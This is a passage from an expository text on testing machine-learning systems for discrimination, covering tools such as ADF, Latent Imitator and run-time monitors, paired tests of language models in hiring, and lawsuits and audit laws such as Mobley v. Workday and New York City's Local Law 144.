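These results came from small networks and tables with at most 20 attributes, and later tools found more discriminatory instances. Ma, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances*, improved the search by starting from better records. They trained a second model on a copy of the data in which they had altered everyone's protected attribute, such as by swapping men and women. Records on which the two models disagreed were likely to be discriminatory instances, so they started the search from those. This raised the average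 number of discriminatory instances that four existing tools found from 1,803 to 3,038.

ADF also needs full access to the network to calculate gradients. A developer has that access, but a regulator or a rejected applicant usually doesn't.

### The version for text

Zhang and colleagues also tested networks that label online comments as toxic or harmless. A comment has no column for race, so they had to list the words for each protected group, including the names of 160 countries. They admit that such lists can never be complete. Sexism, for example, may involve "actor" and "actress" as well as "male" and "female". Listed words can also be ambiguous, since "black" may refer only to a colour.

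ADF starts with a comment that contains one of the listed words and swaps in the alternatives. If the label never changes, ADF uses the gradients to find which of the other words most influences the difference. It replaces that word with one of the ten words closest to it in a standard table of word meanings and tries the swaps again.

One comment in the data objected to a list of racist terms for Jews and African Americans. Replacing "African" with other ethnic groups did not change its label. After ADF replaced "Jews" with "Gypsies", the label depended on which group replaced "African". In the local phase, ADF replaced "many" with "several" and found another discriminatory instance.

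The paired test is still valid here because the two comments ADF compares differ only in the ethnic word. But the ten words closest to "Jews" included "Nazis", "Muslims" and "Germans". These appear in similar sentences but are not synonyms, so the search can easily produce a comment nobody would write.

No earlier fairness-testing tool could handle text, so Zhang and colleagues compared ADF with random word changes. ADF found 2.68 times as many discriminatory instances, again partly because its first phase had found more instances to search around. But random changes found 5,000 instances in 2.9% less time on average, because calculating gradients is slow for networks that read text word by word.

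### Generating more realistic people

Unrealistic inputs are a problem for tabular data too. In *Latent Imitator*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2023) object that earlier tools may test a model on unrealistic cases, such as a 10-year-old who gets a loan. If a network discriminates only among people who can't exist, the test will make it look worse than it is. Zhang and colleagues' own example has a milder version of this problem. ADF treats countries of birth as numbers, so it subtracted one from the code for "missing" and, because the result was out of range, gave the person the last country on the list.

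Latent Imitator generates records of invented people with a generative adversarial network, which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a record, and the other network is trained to distinguish these records from real ones. The generator improves until its records resemble the real data. This training took about 13 minutes for each table.

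The tool then looks for invented people on whom the classifier is nearly undecided, since changing their sex or race is most likely to flip the decision. Suppose the classifier decides on loans:

1. The tool generates a million invented applicants and records the classifier's decision on each and how confident it was.
2. It keeps the decisions with a confidence of at least 70% and balances approvals and refusals.
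3. It finds the flat boundary that best separates the two, working with the random numbers behind each applicant, not with income or age.
4. It moves each of the million lists of random numbers straight to this boundary. If *z* is the list, the boundary is *w·z + b = 0* and *w* has length one, the new list is *z − (w·z + b)w*.
5. The real boundary is probably curved, so the tool also takes a point slightly to either side.
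6. The generator turns the three points into applicants, and the tool runs a paired test on each until one fails.

Changing the random numbers helps because everything the generator produces should look roughly like the real data. Adding a year directly to someone's age might produce an impossible person, but a small change to the random numbers tends to shift age, job and income together plausibly. The tool also works without access to the classifier's internals, as long as the classifier outputs its confidence.

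Xiao and colleagues scored each tool's instances from 0 to 100% for how closely they matched the real data, both in each column and in the relationships between columns. In tests for sex bias on the census data, Latent Imitator scored 81%, ADF 64%, Aequitas 51% and the symbolic method 43%. Latent Imitator was also faster, finding 86,065 discriminatory instances in at most an hour, compared with 11,540 for ADF.

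This answers only part of the objection, because the score describes a whole collection, which can match the averages and still contain some impossible people. The paired test can also make a realistic person unrealistic. The Adult data list some men as "husband", and changing only the sex produces a female husband, a combination that almost never appears in the records. A classifier's decision on that record is weak evidence of how it treats married women.

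A tester who has real records can avoid some of these problems by changing the protected attribute in those records. When Xiao and colleagues did this for race in the census data, 16.3% of the records were discriminatory instances, compared with 7.1% of random inputs. The share was higher among real records for all six combinations of data and attribute in the table below. Agarwal and colleagues had found the same pattern in simpler classifiers. The pattern is the opposite of what Xiao and colleagues' example of the 10-year-old would suggest.

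### Retraining on the discriminatory instances

Researchers want so many discriminatory instances mainly to repair the network. Zhang and colleagues added 5% of the instances ADF found to the training data, retrained the network, and estimated what share of random inputs were still discriminatory. The share fell by 57.2% on average, and for discrimination by sex in the census data it fell from 3.14% to 1.65%. Retraining with instances found by Aequitas reduced the share by 45.1%, and retraining with those found by the symbolic method reduced it by 49.1%.

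The paper also reports a 60.2% cut in discrimination for text, but it measures this differently. Random words don't make sensible comments, so the test used new discriminatory comments that ADF generated from a separate part of the data. After retraining, the network treated 60.2% of these comments consistently. It had learned from examples generated by the same tool, so it would probably do less well on other kinds of biased decisions.

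Xiao and colleagues repeated the experiment on tables and got much weaker results from ADF. They added enough instances to equal 30% of the original data, which they say is close to the quantity that Zhang's team used. These are the shares of random inputs that were discriminatory:

| Data and attribute | Before retraining | After retraining on ADF's finds | After retraining on Latent Imitator's finds |
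|---|---|---|---|
| Census, race | 7.13% | 6.45% | 2.51% |
| Census, age | 10.72% | 8.95% | 5.91% |
| Bank marketing, age | 25.79% | 24.57% | 13.15% |
| German Credit, sex | 14.09% | 12.11% | 11.18% |
| German Credit, age | 41.96% | 36.74% | 29.57% |
| Medical survey, sex | 7.78% | 6.86% | 3.32% |

In this table, retraining on the inputs ADF found reduced the share by between 5% and 17%, far less than 57.2%. The two teams may have prepared the data differently, because their networks gave very different results even before retraining. In the bank data, 4.6% of random inputs were discriminatory for Zhang's team and 25.8% for Xiao's. Each team also had a reason to want its own tool to do best. The 57.2% reduction therefore seems to be what retraining can achieve under favourable conditions, not what a developer should expect.

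In Xiao and colleagues' experiments, retraining reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point on average. It also reduced the difference between groups in how often they got the favourable prediction, but only by about 2 points. This small reduction is unsurprising because the added examples train the network to ignore the protected attribute, and it can still use proxies for that attribute.

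### Watching a system after release

A run-time monitor checks a system's decisions while an organisation is using it. Every decision it checks is about a real person, so it avoids the problem of test cases that describe unrealistic people.

*Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) presents Clemont, a tool that stores every past case and its decision. When a new case arrives, Clemont looks for earlier ones within a chosen distance that got a different decision. If it finds any, it raises an alarm and lists them for people to examine. This test is a simplified version of Dwork and colleagues' condition, so somebody still has to choose the measure of distance.

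The difficulty is speed, because the monitor may have to compare each new case with millions of old ones. Gupta and colleagues sort old cases into an index so that the monitor can skip distant ones. They rebuild the index only occasionally, and between rebuilds the monitor checks the newest cases one by one. They tried this on a sequence of 10.5 million decisions. On the usual fairness datasets, which are much smaller, comparing each case with all the others was fastest.

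Networks trained to be fair set off fewer alarms than ordinary ones, but many still set off some. An alarm is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove discrimination, because any lender with a cut-off will approve someone just above it and refuse someone just below. The absence of alarms is even weaker evidence of fairness, because a lender that wrongly refuses a Black applicant sets off no alarm unless it has also approved a similar white applicant.

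Other monitors compare groups and need only running totals, whereas Clemont has to keep every case. *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) replayed the Broward County COMPAS data in the order events happened. Its monitor raises an alarm if two racial groups' false positive rates, or their shares of reoffenders correctly flagged, differ by more than 10 percentage points. It counted scores of 7 or more as high risk, a higher cut-off than ProPublica's 5. To avoid false alarms from the first few cases, the monitor starts each group's rates at 50%, weighted as if they came from 100 defendants, and the real data gradually outweigh these starting values.

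The monitor had to wait two years before it could count any defendant as not having reoffended, and then it detected the disparity in less than a month. Since the data begin in 2013, it would have flagged the disparity in early 2015, over a year before ProPublica published its findings. Baumeister and colleagues argue that a two-year wait matters little for a tool that courts use for much longer. That is true of the tool, but by early 2015 Broward had already scored nearly all of the 18,610 people in ProPublica's data. A monitor running since the county adopted COMPAS in 2008 might have flagged the disparity in 2010, before any of those people were scored.

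A 95% margin of error is reliable for a single check of a fairness monitor, but an official who checks hundreds of times will probably see even a fair system look biased by chance at some point. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) offers a second type of margin, which has a chosen probability of holding at all times simultaneously, including in the future. This margin is wider, so the monitor takes longer to detect a real bias. The monitor updated both the estimate and the margin in less than a millisecond after each decision.

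### Paired tests of language models

A language model is a neural network that writes text in response to a request, called a prompt. An employer can ask one to score a résumé, and a developer can build it into an agent, a program that takes actions such as rejecting an applicant. Companies that sell online access to their models usually keep the internals secret, so testers can't search them with gradients. Testers have returned to something like Collier's method at St George's. They write a prompt, change a name, a pronoun or a stated group, and compare the answers.

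Unlike the school's program, language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same résumé might score 70 on one run and 75 on the next. If Emily scores 5 points more than Lakisha, the tester cannot yet tell whether the difference is due to the name or to chance.

Noise can easily be mistaken for bias, as Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) learned from an error in an earlier draft of *AgentFairBench*. They had submitted each profile under six names, one for each combination of race and sex, and measured the gap between the highest and lowest scores. The gap was about 2.4 times the difference between two runs on identical input, which they wrongly took as a sign of substantial disparity.

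But the highest and lowest of six random numbers are usually farther apart than two random numbers. If the noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of *σ*, the average distance is 1.128*σ* for two runs and 2.534*σ* for six. The ratio is 2.25 even if the model ignores the names, so noise could explain nearly all of the 2.4.

Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. Suppose a model approves each loan application with a 10% chance, whatever it contains. Two identical applications get different answers 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9). Six identical applications get a mix of approvals and rejections 47% of the time (1 − 0.1⁶ − 0.9⁶). Themis would therefore give this model a causal discrimination score of about 47% when testing six races, although race has no effect on its decisions.

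Morla and colleagues now use two checks. One compares the spread in scores across six names with the spread that noise alone would produce across six runs. The other shuffles the group labels within each set of six scores 10,000 times and counts how often the groups' averages are at least as far apart as they were before shuffling. The second check can detect a small but consistent preference that the first would miss.

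### Free text and refusals

Answers in free text are harder to compare than scores, because two answers can use different words and mean the same thing. CAFFE, a testing tool that Parziale, Catolino and colleagues describe in *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), measures how similar two answers are in meaning. A pair of prompts fails the test if the similarity is below a threshold that the tester sets. The threshold in their experiments was 0.9, where 1 means the answers have the same meaning.

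Parziale and colleagues started from 1,508 pairs of stereotyped sentences in an existing collection. From each pair they extracted a topic, such as emotional sensitivity, and two groups, such as gay men and straight men. A language model then turned these into pairs of prompts, including questions and requests for recommendations. It kept adding prompts until new ones hardly increased the variety of words. The researchers tested the prompts on GPT-4o mini, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B.

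They report finding up to 60% more fairness faults than an existing tool based on metamorphic relations. A metamorphic relation is a rule for how an output should respond to a change in the input. For example, swapping "he" for "she" should not change the meaning of the answer. The paired test checks one such rule. Nobody has a complete list of the real faults in these models, so a tool that reports more faults may also be raising more false alarms.

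CAFFE, for example, pairs a question about how emotional sensitivity affects the lives of gay men with the same question about straight men. A good answer about gay men might discuss prejudice against them, which would be out of place in an answer about straight men, but CAFFE would count a large difference between the two answers as a failure. The method makes more sense for requests where the group is irrelevant, such as help with a cover letter.

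A model may also refuse to answer one prompt of a pair, perhaps because that prompt mentions a sensitive group. Suppose a tester submits 100 pairs of loan applications, and the model refuses to assess 10 of the applicants described as Muslim but none of those described as Christian. If the model's decisions match within each of the other 90 pairs, a tester who drops incomplete pairs will report perfect fairness. The tester has to count refusals as a separate outcome and compare their rates between the groups.

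AgentFairBench avoids much of this by making the model fill in a fixed form with a decision and a score, but testers don't see the reasons for the decision. One version also let the model request more information before deciding. Requesting extra evidence more often for some groups would be a subtler kind of unequal treatment than rejecting them, but Morla and colleagues found no significant difference between groups in how often the model did this.

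### Which job applicants the models favour

Morla and colleagues collected 7,909 decisions in June and August 2026 from three of Anthropic's Claude models (Haiku, Sonnet and Fable) and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They invented 24 job applicants, 12 loan applicants and 12 patients awaiting medical assessment. Each person appeared under white, Black and Hispanic names, both male and female. The prompts ranged from a simple request for a decision to an instruction to imagine a debate between two reviewers. Each decision was a single answer to a single prompt, and the models took no actions, despite the benchmark's name.

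Four of 34 combinations of model, task and prompt showed a statistically significant difference between groups after correction for the number of tests. All four were in hiring, and white men's names scored lowest in each. The highest and lowest groups differed by only 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. Two other combinations came close to significance. White men's names also scored lowest in one of these, but Black men's names scored lowest in the other, which had the largest difference in the study, at 4.5 points.

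In one case the difference was large enough to fail the EEOC's 80% guideline. When Sonnet decided directly, it advanced 50.0% of applicants with white men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names, a ratio of 77%. But each group had only 48 decisions, so the difference was 24 acceptances against 31. Each group also had only five names, so one or two unusual names could have affected the result. Better evidence comes from a second set of 12 job applicants that the team added later, in which white men's names also came last on average.

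This is the opposite of what Bertrand and Mullainathan found with human employers in 2004, but other studies of language models disagree with it and with one another. *FAIRE* (2025) found that the favoured race depended on the model. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored Asian applicants' résumés higher, especially in IT and business development, while Llama 3.3 70B scored them lower, especially in finance. When GPT-4o ranked résumés from best to worst, it placed Black applicants' higher on average (2.6) than Native Americans' (3.8).

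Results can also vary with the résumé. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared the same résumés with and without names. A version of Claude gave well-qualified candidates higher scores if they had a name, whether it was Black, Hispanic or white. A version of Google's Gemini gave one underqualified candidate lower scores with any of these names. A tester who compared only a Black name with no name would have concluded that Claude favoured Black applicants and Gemini penalised them, even though each model treated white names similarly.

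The largest of these studies is *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (2024), published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025. The study randomly recombined the work histories, degrees and skills from 25,000 real résumés for 20 entry-level jobs into about 361,000 fictitious ones, then randomly gave each a name typical of Black women, white women, Black men or white men. It used about 74 times as many résumés as Bertrand and Mullainathan sent out, so chance should affect its results much less. Even so, the disparities did not all run in one direction, according to Morla and colleagues. Recombining real résumés may also produce some odd careers, a problem that Xiao and colleagues tried to solve for data in tables.

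Studies of other tasks have also produced conflicting results. Morla and colleagues cite one in which names typical of Black women led to the least favourable advice across 42 kinds of prompt. They also cite a test of emergency-room decisions that found differences between men and women, though they found none in their own medical cases.

Some of these conflicts probably reflect real differences between models, and others may come from the choice of names, the wording of the prompt or noise. Morla and colleagues describe an experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which instructions to avoid bias removed hiring disparities in simple prompts but failed when the prompts included realistic detail. An employer therefore can't rely on a published result for a similar model. It would have to test the model it uses, with its own prompt and résumés like those it receives, and repeat the test whenever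 any of these changes.

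## Lawsuits, settlements and audit laws, 2019–2026

Few employers have had a legal duty to test their hiring software in this way. In most of the cases before 2019, companies with biased systems faced bad publicity and little else. Amazon extended its delivery areas and Google removed a label, but no regulator fined either company at the time. Since then, regulatory action and lawsuits have led to payments and legal duties, as with Rite Aid's five-year ban from using face recognition, Detroit's settlement with Robert Williams and the Dutch fines. Some lawmakers have also required companies to test their systems before anyone complains.

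### Facebook's housing adverts

In 2016 ProPublica bought a housing advert on Facebook and excluded users whom Facebook had associated with African American, Asian American or Hispanic culture. The Fair Housing Act forbids housing adverts that discriminate by race. On 28 March 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) charged Facebook with violating the Act.

Part of HUD's charge concerned the tools that let advertisers exclude people, including a map on which they could draw a red line around neighbourhoods. Nine days earlier, in a settlement with civil rights groups, Facebook had agreed to remove many of these tools from housing, job and credit adverts. But HUD also alleged that Facebook's delivery system could keep an advert from some groups even if the advertiser wanted to reach everyone.

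Facebook holds an automatic auction each time it has space to show a user an advert. It roughly multiplies each advertiser's bid by the chance that the user will respond, adds an amount for the advert's quality, and shows the advert with the highest total. Suppose a landlord bids $10 per click, and Facebook predicts that 2% of women and 1% of men will click. Ignoring quality, the advert is worth 20 cents when the user is a woman and 10 cents when the user is a man. If the best rival advert is worth 15 cents for everyone, only women will see the landlord's advert, even though the predicted click rates differ by just one percentage point.

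*Discrimination through optimization* (2019), published a few days after HUD's charge, showed that this kind of skew happened in practice. The researchers bought job adverts with identical targeting and measured who received them. In the most extreme cases, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi jobs.

Facebook reported the sex of an advert's audience but not its race, so the researchers used North Carolina's voter records, which list race. They uploaded an audience of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others. Facebook reported where the viewers lived, so the researchers could tell their race from their location. The researchers then swapped the areas and ran the adverts again, so that regional differences would not distort the result.

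They also tested whether users' reactions were responsible. They made the pictures in some adverts almost completely transparent, so people saw a blank space but a computer could still read the image. Facebook delivered these adverts to much the same mix of men and women as the visible versions. Users couldn't react to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have predicted their interest from the pictures' content. Sweeney could not separate these two explanations in her study of Google's adverts.

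Predicted interest caused only part of the skew. Other advertisers tend to pay more to reach women, so an advertiser with a small budget reached more men. The researchers wrote the adverts for the experiments themselves, so the results do not show how many real job or housing adverts had an equally skewed audience.

### What the settlement required

In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, and settled the case the same day. Meta paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Fair Housing Act and about half a minute of its revenue that year. More importantly, the settlement required Meta to stop offering housing advertisers a tool that found users resembling their existing customers, and to change how it delivered housing adverts.

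Meta built what it calls the Variance Reduction System, which works in a loop:

1. Meta runs the advert normally until enough people have seen it to measure the audience.
2. The system compares the people who saw the advert with everyone who was eligible to see it, by sex and by estimated race. Meta does not ask users their race, so it estimates the racial mix from surnames and neighbourhoods, and adds random noise to protect privacy.
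3. If the two differ too much, a controller raises or lowers the advert's value in later auctions. In the landlord's case, multiplying the value for men by 1.6 would bring it to 16 cents, enough to beat the rival advert.
4. The system measures the audience again and repeats the adjustment while the advert runs.

Meta said the controller does not receive any individual's sex or estimated race, so it must base its corrections on other information about users. The surname and neighbourhood estimates are also proxies for race, but Meta uses them here to find a disparity.

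The settlement measured success by variance, the difference between the audience eligible to see an advert and the audience that was shown it. If women are 50% of the eligible audience but receive 38% of an advert's showings, the variance for sex is 12%. By the end of 2023, Meta had to reduce variance to 10% or less for 91.7% of housing adverts when measured by sex and 81.0% when measured by race. An outside reviewer checked Meta's results, and the court could enforce the agreement until June 2026.

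These terms are much more precise than a promise to be fair, but *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) identifies several gaps. The settlement counts showings, not people. If Meta shows an advert once each to 500 men and ten times each to 50 women, both groups receive 500 showings, but ten times as many men as women see the advert. Meta can also reduce variance by showing the advert to fewer people in the favoured group, which helps nobody in the other group. Finally, the terms allow Meta to apply the system only to small advertisers.

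The researchers tested the system with real adverts and found that it reduced variance but raised the cost of reaching each person. Their own alternative reached more users in every group at a lower cost. The extra expense therefore resulted from Meta's design and was not necessary for fairer delivery.

### A tenant score and a student lender

SafeRent sells landlords a score that predicts whether an applicant will be a good tenant. Mary Louis, a Black woman in Massachusetts, had a housing voucher and references from landlords showing that she had paid her rent on time for about 16 years. In 2021 she scored 324, below the 443 the landlord required, and the company managing the building turned her down.

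Louis and another applicant, Monica Douglas, sued in 2022, arguing that the score relied on credit history and debts unrelated to rent but did not account for vouchers, which paid an average of about 73% of the rent. Because Black and Hispanic renters were more likely to use vouchers and tended to have lower credit scores, the plaintiffs alleged disparate impact. SafeRent replied that landlords, not SafeRent, decided whom to accept. In 2023 a federal judge let the housing discrimination claims proceed.

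The court approved a settlement in November 2024. SafeRent agreed to pay about $2.3 million, roughly half of it for the plaintiffs' lawyers. The company admitted no wrongdoing, and the settlement did not establish whether its scoring had broken the law. For five years, SafeRent may not score applicants with vouchers under the model it sells for affordable housing, or recommend that a landlord accept or decline them, unless an independent organisation has validated the score. This restriction applies nationwide, although the payments to applicants were limited to Massachusetts.

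The Massachusetts attorney general, Andrea Campbell, reached a $2.5 million settlement with the student lender Earnest in July 2025 without any applicant having to sue. Campbell alleged that Earnest had failed to test its lending models for disparate impact. One model had used the average default rate at the applicant's college, which worked against Black and Hispanic applicants. A borrower with a good personal record could lose points because former students of the same college had defaulted. Earnest had also automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status and had trained a model on discretionary decisions by its own staff.

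Earnest must now keep written policies for its models, test them regularly for unfair results, and report to the attorney general. Unlike SafeRent, it can keep scoring everyone if it shows that its tests are adequate. Campbell enforced existing consumer protection and lending law, so Massachusetts did not need a specific AI law to require testing.

### Why applicants can sue Workday

SafeRent and Earnest settled before trial, and *Mobley v. Workday* may be the first large case to produce a verdict on hiring software. Employers use Workday's software to collect and sort job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday since 2017 and that employers had rejected him every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Another was for a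 job whose requirements matched the work he was already doing for the same company as a contractor.

Workday argued that the law covers employers and that it is only a software vendor. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument in July 2024, in the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*. Federal job discrimination laws define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin reasoned that a company becomes an agent when employers hand it one of their traditional tasks, such as rejecting applicants, whether a person or a program carries out the task.

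The ruling does not make every software company liable. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to filter out applicants over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not responsible, because its program had no part in choosing whom to hire. Mobley alleged that Workday's tools took part in hiring decisions by recommending some candidates and rejecting others.

Lin also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that secretly screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. The lawyer agreed that an employer who did not know about the screening could not be liable for intentional discrimination. If the vendor could not be liable either, nobody would be. This is a persuasive reason for the ruling, since an employer often cannot see how a vendor's model works.

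Lin dismissed Mobley's claims that Workday discriminated on purpose, because knowing about a harmful effect is not the same as intending it. She allowed the disparate-impact claims to go ahead because, assuming his factual allegations were true, as she had to at that stage, she found it plausible that software caused his rejections. She noted that his complaint cited Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool. That example helped the lawsuit survive, although nobody has proved that the tool harmed any particular woman.

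The EEOC supported Mobley on this point. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) describes the agency's brief as taking the "novel position" that the vendor of an AI system could be directly liable for discrimination the system causes.

### The age collective

On 16 May 2025, Lin allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025). People must choose to join a collective action like this one, whereas a class action normally includes everyone who fits the description unless they opt out.

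The collective covers people who applied through Workday on or after 24 September 2020 and whose applications meet Lin's three conditions. Workday's AI must have scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application; the result must not have been a recommendation to hire; and either the employer must have received that result or Workday must have rejected the applicant automatically.

One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in a job advert with those in a résumé and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin wrote that someone with a "low" result could qualify for the collective. She did not decide whether any result below "strong" would be enough.

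Workday objected that employers use its features differently and that applicants vary in their qualifications. Lin answered that the central question, whether the system puts older applicants at a disadvantage, is the same for all of them. The injury is having to compete on unequal terms, so applicants don't have to prove that they would have got the job, though they might have to prove more to collect damages.

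The 2025 ruling was preliminary, and Mobley had to meet only a low standard. The immediate effect was that other applicants would receive notice of the case. Workday said employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period, and that the notice could go to hundreds of millions of people. Lin replied that the number of people a company may have harmed does not justify withholding notice from them.

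### Rulings in 2026

On 6 March 2026, Lin confirmed that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, HR Dive (2026) reported. Two federal appeals courts elsewhere have ruled that only existing employees can, so the age claim could still fail on appeal regardless of the evidence about the software. In July, Lin refused to let Workday appeal this point before the case ends, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

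On 29 May, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused the plaintiffs' request for data from Workday's tests of its own tools for bias, which made the software harder for outsiders to examine. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) explains that she refused because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the tests to give legal advice. Workday had mentioned its bias testing in a public fact sheet, but Beeler decided that this did not oblige it to disclose the results. Maatman, Brown and Underwood therefore advise other companies to have lawyers direct their bias tests. A company that does so can publicise its testing while keeping unfavourable results secret.

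Beeler also ruled that the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled its customers' applicant data. Some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday.

On 22 June Lin allowed claims under California's job discrimination law. The law can apply even if the applicant lives elsewhere, because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026). Workday is also directly liable under this law for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are. Lin dismissed one plaintiff's new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans and a new theory about Workday's hiring of its own staff, because Lin had not given permission to add them.

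### Workday's filings of November 2026

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked her to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises both filings.

Workday's main argument is that the plaintiffs are challenging several separate tools rather than one system. They object to three features: Candidate Skills Match, a second tool that rates applications, and a third that suggests past applicants to recruiters. Two companies built them using different data, and each employer decides which to switch on. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000. In the plaintiffs' statements, 112 of the employers they applied to had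 switched on one of the features and nearly 500 had not. If those numbers are typical, fewer than one in five of the employers could have used the features on applicants.

Workday also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both sets of employers. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most applications fail anyway. A tool that cut an older applicant's chances from 8% to 6% would do serious harm over many applications, but the two lists of rejections would look the same. Detecting the effect would require comparing success rates for large numbers of older and younger applicants.

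The plaintiffs don't have those rates for age because the data they had obtained did not include it. Their expert therefore did not analyse age, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections. That is a serious weakness in the case, but it also reflects the plaintiffs' limited access to evidence, since the applicant records belong to hundreds of employers and Workday's own tests are secret. In 2025 Lin had suggested that graduation year could often stand in for age.

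Mobley's 100 rejections are also weak evidence of bias. Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, reports the plaintiffs' claim that people submitted more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. At that rate, an applicant would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of being rejected 100 times in a row. But chances vary greatly between applicants and jobs, and people who get an offer usually stop applying. Among so many applicants, some would have a record like Mobley's even without bias.

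Workday told HR Dive that it does not train its tools to use or identify race, age or disability. This does not rule out a disparity through proxies such as a graduation date, since COMPAS did not take race as an input either. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, was the first law in the US to require bias audits of hiring software. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion in the city unless an independent auditor has examined it within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

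The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group. If the tool selects people, the impact ratio is the group's selection rate divided by the rate for the most selected group. The auditor has to do this by sex, by race, and by sex and race together. Suppose a tool decides which of 4,600 applicants to interview, and all of them are Black or white:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
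|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 2,500 | 940 | 37.6% | 1.00 |
| Women | 2,100 | 690 | 32.9% | 0.87 |
| White applicants | 3,500 | 1,340 | 38.3% | 1.00 |
| Black applicants | 1,100 | 290 | 26.4% | 0.69 |
| White men | 2,000 | 800 | 40.0% | 1.00 |
| White women | 1,500 | 540 | 36.0% | 0.90 |
| Black men | 500 | 140 | 28.0% | 0.70 |
| Black women | 600 | 150 | 25.0% | 0.63 |

The tool meets the EEOC's 80% guideline when results are compared by sex alone. When they are compared by race and sex together, Black women do worst, much as darker-skinned women did in Gender Shades. But New York's law sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes an impact ratio of 0.63 has complied with the law and may keep using the tool, although the figure could help a rejected applicant sue under other laws.

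Many tools score people instead of selecting them. For these tools, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants, and compares those shares. This can miss differences among the highest scorers, who may be the only applicants the employer considers. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and exactly half of each group scores above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00. But if the employer interviews only the 100 highest scorers, and 80 of them are men, then 8% of the men and 2% of the women get an interview, a ratio of 0.25.

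The law also does not require audits to test for age or disability bias, so an audit under it would not show whether Workday's screening tools disadvantage older applicants, as the age claim against the company alleges.

### How many employers comply

Few employers have published audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates.

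The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. The city's rules cover only tools that replace human decisions or weigh heavily in them, for example because the employer gives the score more weight than any other factor. An employer can decide that its recruiters use a score as only one consideration among several, and then skip the audit and publish nothing. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't cover it, or is ignoring the law. Employers whose auditors find bad ratios also have a reason to stop using the tool or reconsider whether the law applies, so the published results probably look better than the average tool's results would.

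New York City has done little to check whether employers comply with its audit law. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible department had received only two complaints in about two years. The department had checked 32 companies and found one possible violation, while the comptroller's staff checked the same companies and found at least 17. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but they deter few employers if the city relies on complaints from applicants, who seldom know that a program scored them.

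### Colorado and the European Union

Colorado passed a much broader law in 2024. It would have required companies that build or use AI for important decisions to assess their systems every year and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Before it took effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026 that drops the duty to prevent discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026).

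Colorado's new law mainly requires companies to disclose their use of automated decisions and keep records. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) compares it to the law on credit reports, which gives people a right to an explanation. The new law also prevents developers and their customers from using a contract to shift responsibility for discrimination claims. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* adds that only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Existing discrimination law still applies, but Colorado no longer plans to make companies look for bias in advance.

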